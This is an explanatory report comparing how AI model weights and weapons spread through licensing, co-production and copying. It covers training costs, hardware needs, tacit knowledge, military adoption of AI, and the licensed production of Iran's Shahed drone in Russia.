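# How AI model weights and designs spread through licensing and co-production

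## What is transferred, and by what kinds of deal

Licensing and co-production let a state or company obtain an artificial intelligence (AI) system that another party developed, with that party's consent. The system may be a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, or a weapon that carries autonomy software. This software often includes trained models and lets a vehicle navigate, recognise objects or coordinate with other vehicles without constant human control. Arms makers have sold drawings, tooling and training alongside finished weapons for decades, and US regulations define most of these arrangements. Deals over AI models are much newer, and their terms are less settled. In both trades, a "licence" can mean anything from permission to use a product to help with building its successor, and the recipient's gain depends largely on which of these the deal includes.

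### What training produces

A modern AI model is a neural network: layers of simple calculating units with connections of varying strength between them. In training, the developer runs a very large number of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths whenever the output is wrong. These strengths are the model weights. After training, they are stored as a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download the file under published licence terms, and closed-weight if the developer keeps the file or gives it only to chosen parties. Many open-weight models are only partly open. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, many developers withhold the training data or the full code, and without those nobody else can reproduce the model from scratch.

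Running a trained model (inference) takes the weights, software to load them and specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A usable product needs more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A recipient that gets only the weights has to build or buy the rest.

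Making the next model is a much larger undertaking. Developers collect and clean immense amounts of data, run pre-training on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and then refine the result through labour-intensive post-training. The survey puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Chips make up half to two-thirds of development cost. Research staff make up another quarter to half, which matters for licensing because transferring a model's files does not transfer the staff.

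Developers can spend less by starting from somebody else's model and using fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the first gains some of the second's abilities. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Both methods produce a derivative model. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself surpass the best existing systems.

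### System, design and know-how

A deal can transfer the finished system, the design (for a model, the weights), or the production know-how. Production know-how is everything the recipient needs to make the system again: detailed drawings, tooling, training data, training methods and practised skill. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

Iran's air force in the 1970s shows how large the tacit part of a transfer can be. The Shah's government bought hundreds of American jets within fourteen years. In *Unraveling the Triad*, a study of that build-up, Neuman estimated that maintenance alone for three of the fighter types took more than 10,000 trained managers and technicians in 1978, and that about a quarter of them needed skills that took five to ten years of training and practice.

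### The ladder for weapons

Neuman described an "escalator" on which arms buyers tend to move from repair to overhaul, assembly under licence, making simple components under licence, co-production, and finally their own designs. She found that the first two steps are generally the hardest and slowest. A scale with four levels is enough to judge what a deal transfers.

A buyer of finished weapons can use them and, with training, service them, but the supplier can still cut off spare parts, major repairs and upgrades. If the buyer assembles the weapons from kits, its workers also learn how the parts fit together, but production stops if the supplier stops sending kits.

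Licensed production is the manufacture of another party's design with its permission and usually its help, which gives the buyer a working production line. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the supplier hands over the design and the technology needed to produce the weapon, but the agreement usually leaves it to provide some components or other support. The supplier's remaining leverage lies in those components. The Russian firm VASO built An-148 transport aircraft under a 2005 licence from Ukraine's Antonov, with about 30 per cent of each aircraft reportedly coming from Ukraine. Ukraine banned military exports to Russia in June 2014, yet VASO delivered 15 of the aircraft to the Russian military, the last of them in 2018. SIPRI could not establish whether the Ukrainian parts had all arrived before the ban or whether VASO had found substitutes. VASO's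 parent company announced in 2016 that it would build no more after that order, which suggests that the loss of the parts or the permission eventually had an effect.

In co-production, parties in different countries share the manufacture of one system, often through a joint venture. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for reporting on offset agreements and transactions* defines the term more narrowly, applying it only where an agreement between governments authorises the transfer of technology. Without such an agreement, the same factory work counts as licensed production. In co-development the partners also share the design work, so the recipient learns the reasons behind the design and can change it. Each partner then holds parts or knowledge that the other lacks, so both are harmed if either withdraws.

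One contract can cover several levels of technology transfer, and competition between suppliers can help the buyer obtain more. In 1989 South Korea agreed to buy 120 F/A-18 fighters from McDonnell Douglas for $5 billion: 12 finished, 36 as kits for assembly, and 72 for production in Korea under licence. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Global Arms Trade* (1991), a study for the US Congress, reports that by 1991 the price had risen to $6.2 billion and the Koreans wanted radar, software and composite-material technologies that the company was reluctant to release. They switched to General Dynamics, which offered its F-16 at a lower price with additional technology.

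Sources disagree about how far recipients can advance through licensed production. *Arms and the State* (1992) describes a lower tier of arms-producing states that continue to import critical subsystems and receive little or none of the knowledge they would need to go beyond copying. Iran fits that description. It had signed seven co-production contracts by early 1979, but Bell Helicopter had already suspended work on the country's planned helicopter industry in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment, however, counted $16 billion of arms exports from Israel, Brazil, Spain and South Korea between 1978 and 1988, and named licensed production as a cause of such growth. The later record favours the more optimistic view, although South Korea and Iran each took decades to become licensors. SIPRI records that in 2025 Australia received two K-9 howitzers it had produced under licence from a South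 Korean company, and Iran has since licensed its own Shahed drone to Russia.

### The ladder for models

Deals over models have comparable rungs, though the supplier's hold weakens at different points.

| What the supplier grants | What the recipient can newly do | What the supplier can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access: the model runs on the developer's machines | Use the model without owning chips | All use, at once |
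| Hosting in the customer's country | Keep data and machines under domestic law | Operation, if the supplier still controls the software or the accounts; updates |
| On-premises deployment: weights on the customer's own machines | Run the model without an outside connection, and through a dispute | Updates, support and new versions |
| The right to modify | Fine-tune for a local language or a military task, and make derivative models | Newer base models; legal permission to pass the result on |
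| Training methods and data | Rebuild the model and train a successor | Future help; chips, where its government controls their export |

Users at the bottom of this ladder can lose access if the supplier switches a model off. In June 2026, after a US government directive, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for all customers, and general access to the more widely used one did not return until 1 July. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, not the platforms.

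*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe what the infrastructure is doing and act on it). Hosting a model in a domestic data centre provides much of the legal sovereignty, but it provides operational sovereignty only if local staff can keep the model running against the supplier's wishes.

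On-premises deployment comes closest to making the customer independent of the supplier, but *Sovereign AI* (2025) warns of significant cost, and the customer must find the chips and the engineers. It is also hard to separate from deals that permit modification, because someone who holds the weights in usable form can fine-tune them even if the contract forbids it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese users allegedly put to military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

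Few recipients reach the highest level of transfer. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that even developers that publish their weights do not necessarily disclose the raw training text, how they processed it, or how they carried out later training stages. A recipient can therefore have complete control over a current model without being any closer to making the next one.

### Why suppliers agree and recipients ask

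A supplier's most obvious motive is revenue, which in the arms trade is tied to production scale. Few countries buy enough of their own weapons to keep unit costs tolerable, so officials and executives in most arms-producing states look to exports to pay for the next generation of weapons. The US government has traditionally cared more about alliances and regional influence, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. More recently the two motives have merged. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, recommends making co-development with allies easier as part of rebuilding the US industrial base.

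Suppliers also agree because buyers insist. An offset is compensation that a buyer demands as a condition of an arms purchase. Under the US definitions in the eCFR's *§ 701.2 Definitions*, an offset is direct if it relates to the weapon being sold, such as a licence to make one of its components, and indirect if it does not, such as a line of credit for a local firm's unrelated product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026) gives the example of a military aircraft seller providing training assistance to plant managers in the purchasing country. Virtually all of America's defence trading partners require some kind of offset. In 2015, according to the bureau, US firms reported new offset agreements worth $3.1 billion on associated sales of $8 billion. *Defense Industry Offsets* (2025), a Virginia Tech dissertation, puts offsets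 at 30 to 40 per cent of the value of the world arms trade and concludes that most defence firms could not compete abroad without them.

Exporters withhold some technology. A 2025 executive order redesigned US acquisition around "exportability", which the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC (2026)) explains as building technology protection into weapons early in their development. Suppliers therefore design in the limits on what they will share before they have a buyer.

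Recipients mostly want to build their own industry. Aldisert and Cook (2025), in *Improving Arms Sales, Technology Transfer, and Defense Industrial Cooperation*, surveyed officials from 13 states that have defence procurement agreements with the United States. Building domestic industrial capacity was their main interest, and every respondent rated it at least "important". Thirteen answers, none of them an official position, are thin evidence, but the result is consistent with the laws of some of these states, which require offsets. Their motives include creating jobs and relieving the cost of a large foreign purchase.

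States often seek AI models from abroad because they cannot build their own. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that smaller states cannot develop a national model because of the cost of talent, data and computing, and because of export controls on advanced chips. These states could license a proprietary model instead once Google, Meta and OpenAI dropped their bans on military use. Governments that want more control than licensing gives them speak of sovereign AI, which *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats as a scale from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers.

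Concerns about security of supply have the same effect. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models with satellite navigation, where Europe, though a close US ally, paid for its own Galileo system because Washington might deny it the GPS signal.

These deals may not make buyers more independent. Neuman argued that making weapons at home creates no less dependence than importing them, and the World Peace Foundation's *Internationalization in the arms trade* argues that spreading production across countries can deepen the importer's reliance on the exporter. Buyers of advanced models also have less bargaining power than buyers of fighters. South Korea could play two American fighter manufacturers against each other, whereas the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Suppliers of AI therefore tend to impose conditions on their customers.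 A state may have to limit its technology cooperation with China, for instance, or make security commitments, and the United Arab Emirates accepted such terms in its AI partnership with Washington. Open-weight models reduce suppliers' control for as long as developers keep releasing them.

### Two kinds of licence

All the deals above rest on a commercial licence, which is a contract or set of published terms by which an owner lets others use, build or modify something. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, or knowledge of it, to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover mainly dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. One transfer may need both a commercial and an export licence, and holding one does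 not secure the other. In *Offsets in Defense Trade*, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminds exporters that items offered in an offset may still require an export licence. In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign customers had valid commercial terms, but the government had begun to demand an export licence that Anthropic did not have.

Capability also spreads without a licence, through theft of the design or weights, reverse engineering of a bought or captured product, or independent invention. SIPRI excludes from its transfer records any weapon it is confident a factory built without a valid licence, even if the weapon is identical to a licensed one. Distillation is a licensed use if the model's owner permits it. Otherwise it most resembles reverse engineering, because the copyist learns from the model's behaviour without ever holding the weights.

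## Why a model file spreads differently from a weapon

A supplier that has agreed to hand over model weights can deliver them in minutes. Weapons take far longer, even when both governments are in a hurry. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards, but the first jets did not arrive until August 2024. Ukraine then needed several more months, and had crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. Steckler (2026) cites the case in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, to show how slowly even proven technology reaches the battlefield. Ukraine was only learning to use the aircraft, which is much easier than learning to make them.

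### Moving the file and running it

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, is a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second can transfer it in a little over 13 minutes, and a link a tenth as fast takes over two hours. A courier could also carry it on a pocket-sized drive. Each further copy costs about as much as the disk that holds it and is exact, and software can confirm that every number matches.

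Running the model is harder. The specialised chips that run it, called accelerators, need to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. At 141 GB per chip, seven chips hold 987 GB, just short of the 1,000 GB of weights. Eight hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for the software and for the text the model is working on, shared among everyone using the machine at once. At two bytes per parameter, the file doubles in size and the number of chips roughly doubles. Engineers can also compress each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, and then four chips are enough.

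*Our latest work*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars, with demand still ahead of supply. Eight chips probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars, not including the server and electricity. That is far less than the hundreds of millions it takes to develop a leading system, and almost any state could afford it.

A state can have the same model file as its rival but get much less work out of it if it has less computing capacity. One machine might serve an office or a small research group, but a national service, or thousands of software agents working around the clock, needs a data centre. Countries differ widely in data-centre capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It also expects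 that, through 2030, US export controls will hold back Huawei's most important ways of catching up.

A recipient content with last year's performance can often do without the eight accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. That result rests on benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of small models.

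### Inspection, recall and inputs

| | Model file | Complex weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a further copy | A disk and some electricity | Materials, parts and labour every time |
| Time to transfer | Minutes or hours | Months or years, including training |
| Visibility to inspectors | Almost none for the file; large data centres stand out | Factories, shipments and test sites |
| Recall | None once the recipient has a copy | Rarely the weapon itself, but the supplier can cut off parts and repairs |
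| Continuing inputs | Chips, power and engineers | Components, tooling, skilled labour, ammunition and spares |
| Ageing | No wear, but newer models overtake it within months | Wears out, though upgrades can keep it useful for decades |

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a state needs for a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in several fields, an institution able to run a large construction project, and somewhere to test the device. Most of these leave traces that inspectors can look for. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that US intelligence could follow even South Africa's small, covert programme in reasonable detail. Model weights are harder to spot, because a terabyte in transit looks like any other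 heavy network traffic and one server with eight chips looks like any other server. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the data centre that a state needs to run the model on a large scale.

A supplier can reliably recall a model only if it has kept the file to itself. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's shutdown of June 2026 came three days after the release of Claude Fable 5. It worked because customers had only remote access. If they had held the weights, an order to stop would have depended on their obedience, as it did with US controls on encryption software in the 1990s. Arms makers seldom get their products back either, but an aircraft, unlike a model file, soon needs parts.

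### How a transferred model ages

A model file works as well after five years as on the day it arrived, but other models improve quickly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering). GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

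Suppose a government had received weights as good as GPT-5's, with a score of 150, on the day that model was released. By April 2026 two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, had each released a model that scored about 151. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5, which left the government's copy 12.5 points behind the leader after ten months. Epoch AI reports that by November Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top places. A customer that wants to stay near the front has to return to the supplier for a new version about once a year, which gives the supplier some of the leverage that an arms maker gets from spare parts.

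The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster than the best score has risen. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the lowest cost of reaching set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the decline slows to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Other estimates vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a fall of about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics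 problems and only threefold on another.

The owner of an old file gets only part of this saving. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that reached each score over time, which was often a newer model, such as Luna. They say the cost of a given score has fallen six times faster than the cost of computing. If they are comparing exponential rates, computing gets about a third cheaper each year. Better hardware should then make a fixed file about a third cheaper to run each year, and better software should reduce the cost somewhat further. But the cost of getting equal performance from the cheapest available model falls by more than nine-tenths a year.

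Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the frontier developers less than they seem to, because the newest models are better and also cheaper at any given level of ability. This is true for customers who can buy from either. A government that expects to lose access to the newest model, or cannot legally buy it, has to compare the old file with whatever else it can run at home. The old file keeps all its abilities and costs less to use every year. The same is true for anyone who wants to use it for harm. A dangerous ability released in 2025 is still in the file, and more people own machines that can run it.

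### Why complex weapons resist copying

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that around 1900 latecomers could catch up easily by copying what the leaders had paid to invent, but that they no longer can. Scholars of international relations had long assumed that they still could. In 1905 the Japanese navy mostly deployed British-made warships. By 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. An industrialising country at that time mainly needed capital and shipyards, because ideas spread easily.

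Weapons then became much more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 carried 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 carried 5.6 million. Each added part creates more ways for parts to interfere with each other, and in a jet engine an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. On this account, copying saves effort only if the imitator can build up the necessary industry fairly easily and obtain the inventor's know-how. Complexity makes both harder. An imitator needs an advanced arms industry before it can use stolen plans, and much of the know-how lies in the habits of teams and organisations, which a spy cannot steal.

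Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is China's long effort to match the American F-22, which struggled despite heavy cyber-espionage. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they name jet engines and aerospace software as areas where Chinese industry lagged at the time. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments sign anti-proliferation treaties because technical barriers are not high enough to stop weapons from spreading, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. That omission is serious for licensed production, because a willing licensor can send the trainers, tooling and difficult components that a thief has to do without.

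*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) gives the best-known account of why plans are not enough to build a weapon. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it. Despite having excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, they took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Some of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, not from a lack of skill. Britain provides clearer evidence, because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb itself, yet it still took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a noticeably different design.

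An experiment at the Livermore laboratory in California suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the laboratory chose three young physicists because they lacked knowledge of nuclear weapons, then had them design one from unclassified sources. The experiment tested only design, while most of the practised skill is needed in manufacture. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a state willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their claim is strongest for sophisticated weapons that have to work reliably.

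In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) focuses more on what happens after a state acquires the technology. Horowitz's account, known as adoption-capacity theory, holds that a state needs the money to buy or build an innovation and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. The second requirement is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to gauge their flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for research on international security, argued that size would have been a better measure. Without an agreed measure, analysts can easily blame every slow adoption on a rigid organisation after the fact.

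### When the skill is in the weights

Anyone can copy a trained model's skill, even though nobody can explain it. This makes models an exception to a remark on tacit knowledge by the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors, which Gilli and Gilli quote in a War on the Rocks article about drones: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reprints MacKenzie and Spinardi's definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy in computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and therefore nobody can effectively store or transfer that way. No engineer can spell out how a model's trillion numbers distinguish a tank from a tractor or find the fault in a program, but people can still store and transfer the skill because the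 numbers are in an ordinary file.

Complexity does not stop a model file from being copied either. A model with a trillion parameters has over three million times as many parameters as a modern fighter has components, but someone copying the file does not have to make, fit or understand any of them. The same is true of ordinary software. A stolen copy of the F-35's code, though perfect, would be nearly useless without the aircraft, whereas a general-purpose model runs on chips that companies all over the world buy for other reasons.

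Much of Gilli and Gilli's argument, and most of MacKenzie and Spinardi's, therefore doesn't apply to using a model. Both still apply to making the next one, since the developer's staff do not come with the weights. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a weapon can in effect be "uninvented" if its designers die without training successors. A model still works after its makers are gone, but a recipient that never had such people is in the same position as a country that has lost its weapon designers when it tries to build a new one.

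The recipient of a model file still needs staff who can tell when the model has gone wrong. Weapons designers made a similar point about simulation programs when MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed them. American weapons laboratories had put much of what they knew into these programs, which ran to as many as a million lines, but the designers insisted that the programs still needed human judgement. Current AI models supply far more of the judgement themselves. But when Epoch AI gave six of them real tasks from its own office in November 2026, none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

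Horowitz's theory needs the least revision. A transferred file removes most of the development cost, which was the financial hurdle, but does not change the recipient's organisation.

### Integration, testing, data and doctrine

Steckler's study is a good test of that organisational half because it covers the American military, which has more money than any other and domestic access to the best models. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used that experience and interviews with officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers to sort the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups: technical, cultural, bureaucratic, political, industrial, testing, integration and oversight. Problems with mass production and autonomous navigation may be specific to physical machines, but Steckler expects the rest to recur, in milder or different forms, with AI that is only software.

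The clearest case involves equipment the Army already owned. In Iraq in 2006, a task force teamed drones with Apache helicopters and kept adjusting its methods. The commander of the aviation brigade involved said mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with Shadow drones under one command, as a stopgap after it gave up an older scout helicopter, and treated the drone as an extra sensor for the pilots. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in winds the Apache could handle, and the pilots were already too busy to manage it, so units began leaving it at home. The Army kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because officers who reported success got promoted. Much the same pairing had worked in Iraq, where the unit was free to experiment, as one would expect from Horowitz.

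Software can also be hard to adopt. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. The update would have been easy to transfer, but the captain had no doctrine or training to go by. A foreign navy that licensed the same software would have to develop the doctrine and training itself or buy them as part of the deal.

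Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, is the best evidence for very fast diffusion. According to an intelligence official whom Steckler cites, image-recognition models raised the number of targets it could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. But the Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017, and it already had data feeds, trained users and a place in the chain of command when Claude was added. A recipient with a comparable system could gain as quickly from a licensed model, but one without it would first have to build it. Steckler adds that the faster strikes in Iran have not brought strategic success, so even a large gain in output may change little.

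Data is a particular weakness for recipients because a supplier cannot easily provide it. A general model contains little information about a given army's radios, terrain or paperwork. The recipient needs its own labelled records to adapt the model, and few armed forces keep them. The manager of a US Army programme to supply AI said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy technologist said that warships capture only "miniscule percentages" of the data they generate. Most recipients are unlikely to be better organised.

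Slow testing is justified, but how long it takes depends partly on what losses the user can accept. The US Navy's Fire Scout unmanned helicopter first flew a year after the contract, then spent six years in development and trials before it was cleared for operations. Ukraine has cut approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, because the drones are cheap and soldiers stop using the ones that fail. Digital tools are cheaper to test than aircraft, though Steckler doubts that anyone has realistic tests for the confusion of war.

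These findings come from one very large military that has not had to fight for its country's survival in decades. Steckler expects a major war to remove most of the political and bureaucratic delay and some of the cultural delay. A small state under attack might therefore adopt a licensed model faster than the Pentagon adopts its own, if it has the engineers.

### Drones: a model inside a machine

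A drone with autonomy software is a weapon that carries a model file. The trained model can be copied onto a thousand drones as easily as onto one. A 2025 report that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes remained imprecise. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, supplies guidance modules for $300 a drone.

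The airframe limits what the model can do. A small drone can carry limited weight and power, and the best object-recognition models that fit on such devices perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Each model must also work with a particular camera and flight controller. In Ukraine, where some airframes are handmade and others are 3D-printed or factory-made, engineers spend hours fitting new software to them.

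A producer that licenses autonomy software still has to get the hardware, and control of that is split between countries. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson processors, which Russia buys through grey-market dealers despite the sanctions. A drone needs just one small processor, so smugglers can supply a drone force far more easily than a data centre. Most producers depend on China for motors, batteries and simpler chips. Building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", according to one manufacturer Steckler quotes, because American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons. Ukraine has tried for years to do without Chinese components and has not fully managed it.

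Simple airframes are nevertheless much easier to copy than fighters. The American firm SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed drone to make its own LUCAS. It won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. This does not contradict Gilli and Gilli, whose argument concerns complex weapons, but the barrier to copying they describe does not apply to the kind of drone that now matters most in Ukraine and the Gulf. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many LUCAS drones it could build. Even with a licence and Iranian help, Russia had to set up a production line at Alabuga to get Shaheds in large numbers.

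## Licensed manufacture of Iran's Shahed drone in Russia

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian one-way attack drone, a propeller-driven flying wing that carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms to a preset point and explodes there. It has a range of about 2,000 kilometres and needs no runway because a booster rocket can launch it from the back of a truck. Iran shipped its first Shaheds to Russia in mid-August 2022, six months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Three years later Russian factories were making thousands a month, and by 2026 Russian engineers had moved on to new jet-powered airframes. Outsiders can trace this licensing deal in unusual detail because hackers published some of the contract papers and Ukrainian investigators take apart the wreckage.

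### Terms in the leaked papers

In February 2024 the hacking collective Prana Network released 10 gigabytes of data from Sahara Thunder, a Tehran company that brokers arms deals for the Iranian state. The data included 45 documents on its dealings with Alabuga JSC, the state-owned company that runs Russia's Alabuga industrial zone. *Airborne Axis*, a study by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, uses these documents to reconstruct the deal. C4ADS does not vouch for the documents and could not establish who was behind the hack, but it compared them with company registers, flight data and parts from downed drones. The changes in successive drones fit the plan in the documents.

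Engineers from Alabuga spent ten days at Iranian drone factories in November 2022 and reached an initial agreement. Sahara Thunder would deliver 6,000 drone kits, along with blueprints and source code for components that included the engine, avionics, booster rocket and warhead. It also promised 300,000 hours of training in Iran and another 300,000 at Alabuga, which together come to about 300 working years if these are trainee-hours. Alabuga was to make 2,400 drones a year, with at least 90 per cent of production in Russia, and reach 6,000 within two and a half years. Under these terms Iran would keep control of hardly any critical components, whereas most licensors keep control of some.

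*From $300K to $70K* (Khomenko, 2025) reports that the prices in the papers start at more than $370,000 a drone, then fall to $290,000 for an order of 2,000 and about $193,000 for an order of 6,000. At that last price, 6,000 drones cost $1.16 billion, but the contract total is 108.5 billion roubles, or about $1.75 billion. The total also covers technology, equipment and source code, which could account for the other $590 million, though C4ADS thinks the unit price already includes some training, licence and infrastructure costs. Iran has quoted a production cost of $30,000 to $50,000 a drone. Even at the upper figure, building 6,000 would cost only $300 million, so most of Russia's money went on know-how, equipment and Iran's profit.

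Both governments backed the deal, so export licensing was no obstacle, but sanctions complicated payment. Alabuga's subsidiary agreed to wire dirhams to a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, and the Russian side also paid in gold. A handwritten form from March 2023 records a delivery of almost 1.8 tonnes of gold, worth $104 million.

### From kits to local production

Iran was training Russians before the two sides had agreed on a factory. Sherman (2026), in *Analyzing Iranian-Russian UAV Touchpoints and Innovation*, reports that Iran showed drones to Russian personnel at Kashan airfield in June 2022 and trained Russian officials for several weeks that summer. Iranian instructors later reportedly taught Russian crews at a base in Crimea. Sherman argues that teaching in person lets instructors correct mistakes immediately, and that the Iranians could also bring home lessons from what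 they saw. These early courses covered how to use the drone. Training for the factory followed under the contract, and in April 2023 Alabuga's director led a second delegation to Iran to collect source code and receive more instruction.

*From Shahed to Geran*, a September 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the next stages through the letters painted on the drones. The first drones Ukraine recovered, in September 2022, had the Russian name Geran-2 and the letter M, but their main components were Iranian. In 2023 Alabuga began assembling the Ы series from Iranian components, and its first drones were almost identical to the M series apart from the letter.

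The К series came out the same year from a second factory, the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, and changed the design much more. Kupol replaced the airframe's honeycomb lining with foam and fitted a Russian satellite receiver, flight controller and warhead. It used two Chinese copies of a German engine, the Limbach L550E. The Iranian engine was also a reverse-engineered Limbach, which helps explain why Kupol found substitutes so quickly. Once China could supply the engine and Russia the electronics, Iran lacked the kind of leverage Ukraine had over the An-148.

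The work did not need many experts. Iran International, summarising a CNN investigation in December 2024, described Alabuga's workforce as young and low-skilled, made up of Russian teenagers and African women. The factory had evidently divided assembly into tasks that newcomers could learn quickly, unlike much of the maintenance on the Shah's fighters.

By August 2025 analysts and intelligence officials believed that 90 per cent of production stages took place at Alabuga or elsewhere in Russia, according to the CNN report *Russia built a massive drone factory to pump out Iranian-designed drones* by Cotovio, Vandoorne and colleagues. The figure covers stages of production, so the plant could still rely heavily on imported parts. Its director said that aluminium bars came in and engines came out. A Western intelligence official told CNN that Iran was gradually losing control of the product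 and that Moscow wanted to avoid future negotiations with Tehran. The official also said that Iranian companies had complained of missed payments, which CNN could not verify. The Institute for the Study of War's *Adversary Entente Task Force Update, August 13, 2025* likewise concluded that Russia had become much less dependent on Iran.

### Output and unit cost

Estimates of output differ by a factor of three or more. Ukrainian intelligence told CNN in August 2025 that Alabuga was making more than 5,500 drones a month. Long War Journal's *Russia reportedly sending Iran drones for use against the US and Israel* (2026) gives an estimate of 2,700 a month for all of Russian industry in mid-2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Major Developments at Alabuga SEZ Point to Significant Expansion* worked from the director's boast of a ninefold increase, which on one reading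 implied about 18,540 a year, or 1,545 a month, and warned that even this might be too high. Some of the gap may exist because only some estimates include decoys and other models. Production clearly exceeded the plan, since the contract called for only 200 drones a month and Alabuga finished its 6,000 about a year early.

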